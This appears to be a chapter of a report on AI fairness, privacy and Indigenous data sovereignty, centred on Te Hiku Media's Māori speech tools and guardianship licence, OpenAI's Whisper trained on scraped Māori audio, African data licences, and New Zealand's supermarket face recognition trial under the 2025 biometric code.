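Measuring an accuracy gap between groups takes far fewer group labels than training on them. If a model's error rate for a group is around 10%, a random sample of 900 members is enough to estimate it to within about two percentage points. Chang and Shokri's fairness method, by contrast, needs a group label for every training record. A company that only wants to measure the gap could therefore ask a few thousand paid volunteers for their ethnicity and not ask its other customers, provided the volunteers were reasonably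 typical of them. Estimating the rate of very rare errors, such as false face matches, would take a larger sample.

### Synthetic faces, more data and outside audits

A face recognition developer could avoid using real people's photographs almost entirely by training on computer-generated ones. Science News' *Can fake faces make AI training more ethical?* describes an experiment by Pavel Korshunov, Ketan Kotwal and colleagues at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland. They trained recognisers on about 10,000 synthetic faces, balanced by ethnicity, and another on 10,000 real faces from an existing collection. The recogniser trained on real faces was right 85% of the time on average, 90% for white faces and 81% for African ones. One trained on synthetic faces averaged 75%, but its accuracy varied a third as much between groups.

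Those figures imply that the synthetic faces also made recognition worse for African faces, because accuracy varied so little around 75% that no group could have come close to 81%. The researchers hope to do better by training first on synthetic faces and then on real faces of people who have consented. Synthetic faces already solve much of the consent problem, and the developer knows each one's intended ethnicity without labelling a real person. But the image generator was trained on thousands of real photographs, and the protection fails if the generator reproduces one of them.

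Collecting more data from a small group deals with memorisation more directly. If each person's influence is proportional to 1/n, doubling the group's data halves it. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (2024) found that the risk falls steadily as a model gets more examples of each category, but that protecting the most vulnerable records would take a very large number. Some groups are too small to provide that many. For example, a people with 6,000 speakers of its language can't provide 100,000 voices. Doubling the data by recruiting more people would also put twice as many members of the group in the dataset. Each would be at lower risk of detection through the model, but all of them would be at risk if someone stole the data.

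A trusted third party could audit a company's model for performance gaps without giving the company access to anybody's ethnicity label. The auditor would hold a test set with people's ethnicities, run the model on it and report only the error rates for each group. The National Physical Laboratory's test of British police software worked much like this, with 401 volunteers. However, an audit would not prevent memorisation, and the auditor would hold the sensitive list and might be hacked or receive a court order. The auditor should also avoid reporting results for groups so small that readers could guess who is in them.

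### People who never gave their data

All these defences protect the people in a dataset. According to Strobel and Shokri, a model is supposed to reveal general patterns in a population, and it violates privacy only if it reveals something about a particular person's record beyond those patterns. By that standard, a recogniser that works perfectly on Tibetan faces could be completely private, because nobody could tell which Tibetans' photographs it was trained on. The police could still use it to find any Tibetan whose picture they had.

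If 5,000 Tibetans supplied the photographs, membership inference would threaten only those 5,000, but the police could use the finished recogniser on millions of Tibetans, including those who refused to be photographed.

Reducing one of these dangers can increase the other. More photographs from a minority make each contributor harder to detect, but they also make the recogniser better at finding everyone else in the group. If synthetic faces become good enough, developers will be able to close a performance gap without asking the minority for anything, and its members will no longer be able to slow the work down by refusing.

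## Whether communities can control what is done with their data and models

Even if a community cannot stop outsiders from building AI without its help, it may still control the data and models it makes itself. The best-documented attempt to do this comes from Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster founded in 1990 and collectively owned by five iwi (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand.

### How Te Hiku Media built its speech tools

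By 2017 Te Hiku had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive, so Te Hiku worked with a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, to automate the job.

Speech recognition software learns from recordings paired with the correct text. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* describes how Te Hiku turned first to elders and then to the wider community. In ten days, 2,500 people recorded more than 200,000 phrases, or over 300 hours of speech. Te Hiku built its own platform for the recordings because it did not want to sign rights over to a global platform.

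Te Hiku's software transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy and bilingual speech with 82%, according to *Maori Text to Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026). Few communities could easily repeat this. In the talk *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022), Mahelona, one of Te Hiku's leading technologists, put its funding at $15 million and said it had to build its own models because big technology companies did not yet see an economic opportunity in the language.

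Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* explains why Te Hiku does not simply open its tools and data to everyone. It argues that most Māori may lack the resources to benefit from a free public tool, so open access would mainly help people who already have those resources, and Māori would be letting themselves be "colonised digitally". The technologist Amber Craig makes a similar argument in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), warning that companies will take Māori data abroad and "sell it back to our own people".

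Some of the recordings also contain valuable knowledge. *How a Māori Radio Station Became an AI Pioneer*, by kriskrug, describes a talk in which Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, mentioned elders explaining which side of a tree to take bark from. Te Hiku expected drug companies to want its recordings about traditional medicine.

Taiuru, a Māori ethicist who has also drafted Māori data licences, was unsympathetic when commenting on a dispute between Te Hiku and the translation company Lionbridge. Taiuru called Māori "perhaps the biggest culprit" in commercialising their own language, pointing to an online dictionary that charges its users, and complained that nobody speaks out until a Māori-owned business is under threat. The criticism has some merit, because a guardian that stops others from building on its tools also protects its own lead. But Te Hiku is a charity that belongs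 to tribes, so private profit is an unlikely motive.

### How the guardianship licence works

Other developers use Te Hiku's speech recognition through an API, which lets their software send audio and get text back without needing a copy of the model. Kukutai (2024) explains in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that developers must first sign a legally binding agreement not to use the system for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data or building collections of Māori text or speech.

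Without the ban on building collections, a company could run years of Māori radio through Kaituhi, Te Hiku Media's transcription website, and train a rival model on the transcripts. Kaituhi's licence explicitly treats this as a violation. Customers keep guardianship of the audio they submit and decide whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service.

Te Hiku can enforce these terms by cutting a customer off or suing for breach of contract. It can probably notice if someone uploads a suspicious amount of audio, but it cannot see what an honest-looking customer does with the transcripts. A police contractor could submit a few recorded calls a day and look much like a journalist.

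All of Te Hiku's partnerships with outside agencies come under the licence, according to ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. With Te Hiku's permission, a New Zealand government lab made it the default for cultural content and planned to embed the terms in each image, report or video so that they would not get lost (Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*). Te Hiku also accepts conditions on recordings supplied for its tools, including that nobody may profit from access to them or reuse them in ways the parties have not agreed to (RNZ, 2024).

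A newer project goes further and withholds the model. Te Taka Keegan, an associate professor, helped build software that reads Māori text aloud in the voice of a speaker named Katipa. Anyone who had the model could make that voice say anything. Keegan has been discussing its guardianship with Katipa's three iwi because it "needs to sit with them" rather than with the university. 1News' *What is real?* (2025) reports that the project aims for each iwi to have a voice in its own dialect. But the arrangement is fragile because it depends on a company that donated web hosting and computing power for one year.

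### What OpenAI's Whisper learned without asking

OpenAI obtained Māori speech without any such agreement. In September 2022 it released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that 1,381 of those hours were in Māori, more than four times as much as Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded.

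Whisper still transcribed Māori poorly. OpenAI's paper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), reports word error rates, which count wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words actually spoken. The rate for Māori was 94.5% with the smallest model and 38.5% with the best one, which had a rate of about 4% for English on the same test. Te Hiku's 92% accuracy would mean an error rate of roughly 8%, although it comes from a different test. Carefully collected speech therefore seems to have improved accuracy far more per hour than the speech OpenAI found online.

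Te Hiku objected to how OpenAI got the data as well as to the quality of the result in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), Te Hiku asked who gave developers access to Indigenous data and the right to make something from it and then give that away.

In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user mmitchell then proposed that Whisper's developers retrain it without Māori. Sanchit Gandhi replied that only OpenAI could do this, because it had released the models but not the training data. Whisper chooses a language before it transcribes, so Gandhi suggested that users instead set the probability of Māori to zero, which prevents the model from choosing it. But each user would have to do this voluntarily, so it wouldn't stop anyone who wanted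 to eavesdrop on Māori speakers.

Mahelona joined the discussion to say that Te Hiku wanted to know which recordings OpenAI had used and how it had obtained them, but did not want OpenAI's data. Gandhi could say only that OpenAI had scraped the audio from the web.

Four years later, recalling Whisper is even less realistic. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes it as still the default for open speech recognition and notes that developers have trained other models on its transcripts. Whisper's ability to recognize Māori speech could pass to some of those models and remain there even if OpenAI deleted every copy of Whisper.

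People can also improve the released models without needing anyone's approval, as two projects have done. *Whisper Small Maori* is one of the smaller versions of Whisper, trained further on FLEURS, a public collection of sentences read aloud by native speakers. Its error rate on Māori is 30.5%, compared with the 59.5% that OpenAI's paper reported for that version before the extra training. *Fine-Tuning Whisper for Automatic Speech Recognition in Baniwa* (2026) adapts Whisper to an Indigenous language of the Upper Rio Negro for which recordings are scarce.

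### What each tool can stop, and who enforces it

| Tool | What it can stop | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed licence for an online tool | Banned uses by customers the community can identify | The community, by cutting off access or suing |
| Licence on a downloadable dataset | Unauthorised use by companies that fear a lawsuit | Whoever holds the rights, in court |
| Label on an archive or sample | Misuse by people who want to act properly | Nobody |
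| Standard for recording where data came from | Honest mistakes about origin and consent | Buyers, funders or archives that insist on it |
| Data and computers in the community's hands | Copying by outsiders without access | The community, with locks and encryption |

African researchers have mostly used licences to set who pays for data and how the income is spent. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes a licence for ten hours of recorded isiXhosa, a South African language. Anyone may use the recordings for research. Companies need a separate agreement and must pay, unless they are African, and all the income has to go towards creating more language data. The framework drew on Te Hiku's kind of licence and on Nwulite Obodo, a 2024 licence for African datasets.

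A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if its largest shareholding is African. A foreign firm might avoid this restriction by setting up a local partner. The published terms do not forbid surveillance. The rights holders could refuse to license a police contractor, but the terms do not require them to, and an African contractor would get its licence free.

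Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year, which looks far too optimistic. They assume monthly income of 1% of what the dataset cost to create, growing by 20% a quarter. Over twelve months, that adds up to about 16% of the original cost, which would pay for fewer than two more hours at the same price. The licence may still be fairer than giving the data away, but growing a dataset quickly would take much higher fees or outside funding.

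The lack of a suitable licence has kept at least one dataset private. Volunteers in an earlier project translated more than 5,000 sentences of Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, into English. The project did not release the translations because there was no African-centred licence that would benefit the people who created them. This kept the data from exploitative companies, but also from everyone else, including developers who might have built a useful translator.

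Local Contexts labels are digital tags that tell visitors to an archive where material came from and how its community wants people to treat it. They do not restrict anyone legally. The Passamaquoddy, a people of northeastern North America, have labelled wax cylinder recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. Three Māori tribes have labelled a national biodiversity database, and another has labelled DNA samples that a commercial laboratory collected from the environment. A careful researcher will follow the labels, but a program that scrapes audio may not read them.

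IEEE, the engineers' professional body, has a standard on the provenance of Indigenous data. If a dataset carries a reliable record of its origin, a developer can't plausibly claim not to have known whose it was. Such a record would have answered Mahelona's question about Whisper, but only if OpenAI had kept it and chosen to publish it.

Communities depend least on other people's goodwill when they physically control the computers they use. Te Hiku runs its computing cluster in its home town of Kaitāia. The Māori company Āhau makes an app in which families record their ancestry, which many Māori consider sacred. The app keeps this information encrypted on the families' own devices or on a computer belonging to their kinship group. Āhau has no copy, so a hacker who broke into the company would find no family trees, and a court could not order the company to hand them over. A court could still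 order the families to do so.

Others want the same kind of control. Craig says that Papawai Marae, a Māori community centre, is considering how to recover data about its land and water and host it at the marae. In the United States, Tallgrass Institute's *From Tribal Digital Sovereignty to Values-Aligned Due Diligence* reports that tribal digital sovereignty now covers models, contracts and data centres as well as data.

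These tools have changed what people do with data, but mostly before any conflict arose. Keegan withheld a voice, the Oshindonga translators withheld sentences, and a government lab adopted terms it could have ignored. None of the published accounts describes a court stopping a company or a state from breaching one of these licences. The clearest conflict with a large company was over Whisper, where the objectors got an explanation but no change to the model.

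### New Zealand's biometric code and the supermarket cameras

A law can bind companies that never signed a licence. New Zealand's Biometric Processing Privacy Code of 2025 sets rules for organisations that use people's faces or other bodily features to identify them. The privacy commissioner, Michael Webster, said that organisations introducing such technology would have to assess its impact on Māori (RNZ, 2025), but the Code does not give Māori a veto.

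Its most prominent test is in supermarkets. From February to September 2024, Foodstuffs North Island, one of New Zealand's largest grocery groups, tried live face recognition in 25 stores. *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*, from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, reports that the cameras scanned faces almost 226 million times, including repeat visits, and raised 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208. The system deleted nearly all images within a minute. Each store kept its own watchlist, and two trained employees had to check every match.

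Webster found in June 2025 that Foodstuffs' facial recognition trial had complied with the Privacy Act and reduced harmful behaviour. The company's evaluator estimated that serious harm had fallen by 16%, but that estimate is open to doubt because comparison stores without cameras stopped reporting regularly, so the evaluation came to rely on changes over time. Sagen points this out in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for a civil liberties group.

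Sagen also counts 117 possible failures in how staff checked alerts, rather than the 13 in news reports. Most of the additional cases involve missing or unclear notes, which don't prove that staff accused the wrong person. The stores did not record shoppers' ethnicity, so nobody can tell whether the mistakes fell mainly on Māori. In one public case, a Māori woman said a store had misidentified her as a shoplifter, according to IAPP's *Alleged bias observed in NZ retailer's facial recognition program* (2024).

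The commissioner's Māori Reference Panel opposed the cameras altogether. According to Warner's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, the panel feared they would make blanket surveillance normal and harm Māori customers disproportionately. The panel also mentioned that people depend heavily on supermarkets for food and that two companies dominate the market, according to RNZ (2025). Shoppers who object to face recognition may therefore have no other place to buy food.

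Webster also worried about bias, because developers had not trained the software on New Zealanders, but he drew a different conclusion. He wanted businesses to have software that suited the local population, and he supported research with people who had agreed to take part. A supporter of equal accuracy would take the same position. For the panel, better recognition of Māori faces would resolve one complaint but also make the blanket surveillance more effective.

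Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) shows what one organisation does under the Code. The company consulted two Māori data specialists and checked its plans against a governance model published by a Māori trust. Signs are in Māori and English. Anyone the system misidentifies can choose to settle the matter according to tikanga, or Māori custom. The company was already consulting outsiders before the trial, so these measures are not all due to the Code.

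The assessment also raises the match threshold from 90% at the start of the trial to 93%. It misleadingly calls this an "accuracy level". A 93% threshold doesn't mean that 93% of alerts are right, and staff confirmed only 69% of alerts in the trial.

Nobody may train software on shoppers' images, so Māori customers are not unknowingly helping to improve facial recognition. The rule also means the system will not get better at telling Māori faces apart by training on those images. The assessment provides for regular bias reviews but gives no error rates for Māori.

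Foodstuffs is keeping the cameras, which the independent evaluator estimates had prevented 369 serious incidents by July 2026. B2B News' *Foodstuffs expands facial recognition rollout to fourth Christchurch supermarket* (2026) reports 531 confirmed matches in a separate South Island trial and, the company says, no misidentifications. Other retailers have followed. The hardware chain Bunnings planned a trial in two Hamilton stores with the same 93% threshold, according to Otago Daily Times' *Facial recognition tech trialled at Briscoes, Rebel Sport*.

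Māori objections therefore changed how the supermarkets use face recognition but not whether they use it. The changes have some value for a shopper who gets a proper apology after a false match, but they fall well short of the authority to control that the CARE principles require. Under those principles, the panel's refusal, or that of a body with a stronger mandate, would have been binding.

### Where control runs out

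Whisper showed that a licence on one collection does not protect speech that is already online. Mahelona advises communities not to store their data on "free" platforms such as YouTube and Facebook. That helps with future recordings, but a language needs broadcasts, songs and videos that people can easily find, and a station could not hide all its programmes from scrapers without also hiding them from learners.

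A state can often get data regardless of what a community or company has promised. The supermarkets will give watchlist information to the police if the law compels them to. New Zealand's 2018 census missed nearly a third of Māori, and the statistics office later added many people from other government records, so people who had deliberately avoided the census could still be counted. A hostile state can also take data without asking. Israel's army, for example, trained a model on Palestinian calls it had intercepted.

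Te Hiku also works in unusually favourable conditions. Māori make up about 17% of New Zealand's population, tribes have considerable economic power, and a founding treaty upholds Māori authority over their treasures, which legally include the language. But Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. She concludes that the best defence against misuse may be "Māori communities themselves". Uyghurs in China have neither the courts nor the political power to enforce a licence like Te Hiku's against the police.

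### What withholding data still achieves

Defenders of community control can reply that a restriction is useful even if a determined opponent can get around it. Suppose somebody searches transcripts of Māori phone calls for a three-word phrase, and a system's mistakes on different words are independent. A system that gets 92% of words right will catch the phrase 78% of the time. One that gets 61.5% right, roughly the best result in OpenAI's paper, will catch it 23% of the time. Te Hiku denies eavesdroppers the more accurate system by requiring a signed agreement for access to its model.

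The protection weakens each time the speaker uses the phrase, as it does when activists walk past several cameras. If the speaker uses the phrase in five calls, the less accurate system has a 73% chance of detecting it at least once, and further training on public recordings would raise that chance. Withholding data therefore works best against a small company or police force that would not pay to improve the software, and does little against an intelligence agency.

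Māori speakers kept control and got a tool that appears to be much more accurate than Whisper, whereas refusal often leaves a community with a worse service. Jones told NZ Herald (2024) that no proficient Māori speakers were involved in making the big companies' AI tools. A company that wants its product to sound right to Māori listeners still needs proficient speakers, who can ask for something in return.

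Communities can also bargain for data that others hold about them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Māori tribes used a platform run for the tribal leaders' forum to obtain official vaccination figures detailed enough to target outreach block by block. The government kept the underlying records, but the tribes could use the data for purposes they chose.

Communities have the most bargaining power before a model is public. While Te Hiku alone held its recordings, a company that wanted them had to discuss terms. After OpenAI released Whisper, Te Hiku could ask where the Māori speech used to train it had come from, but nothing Te Hiku could withhold would reverse the release.
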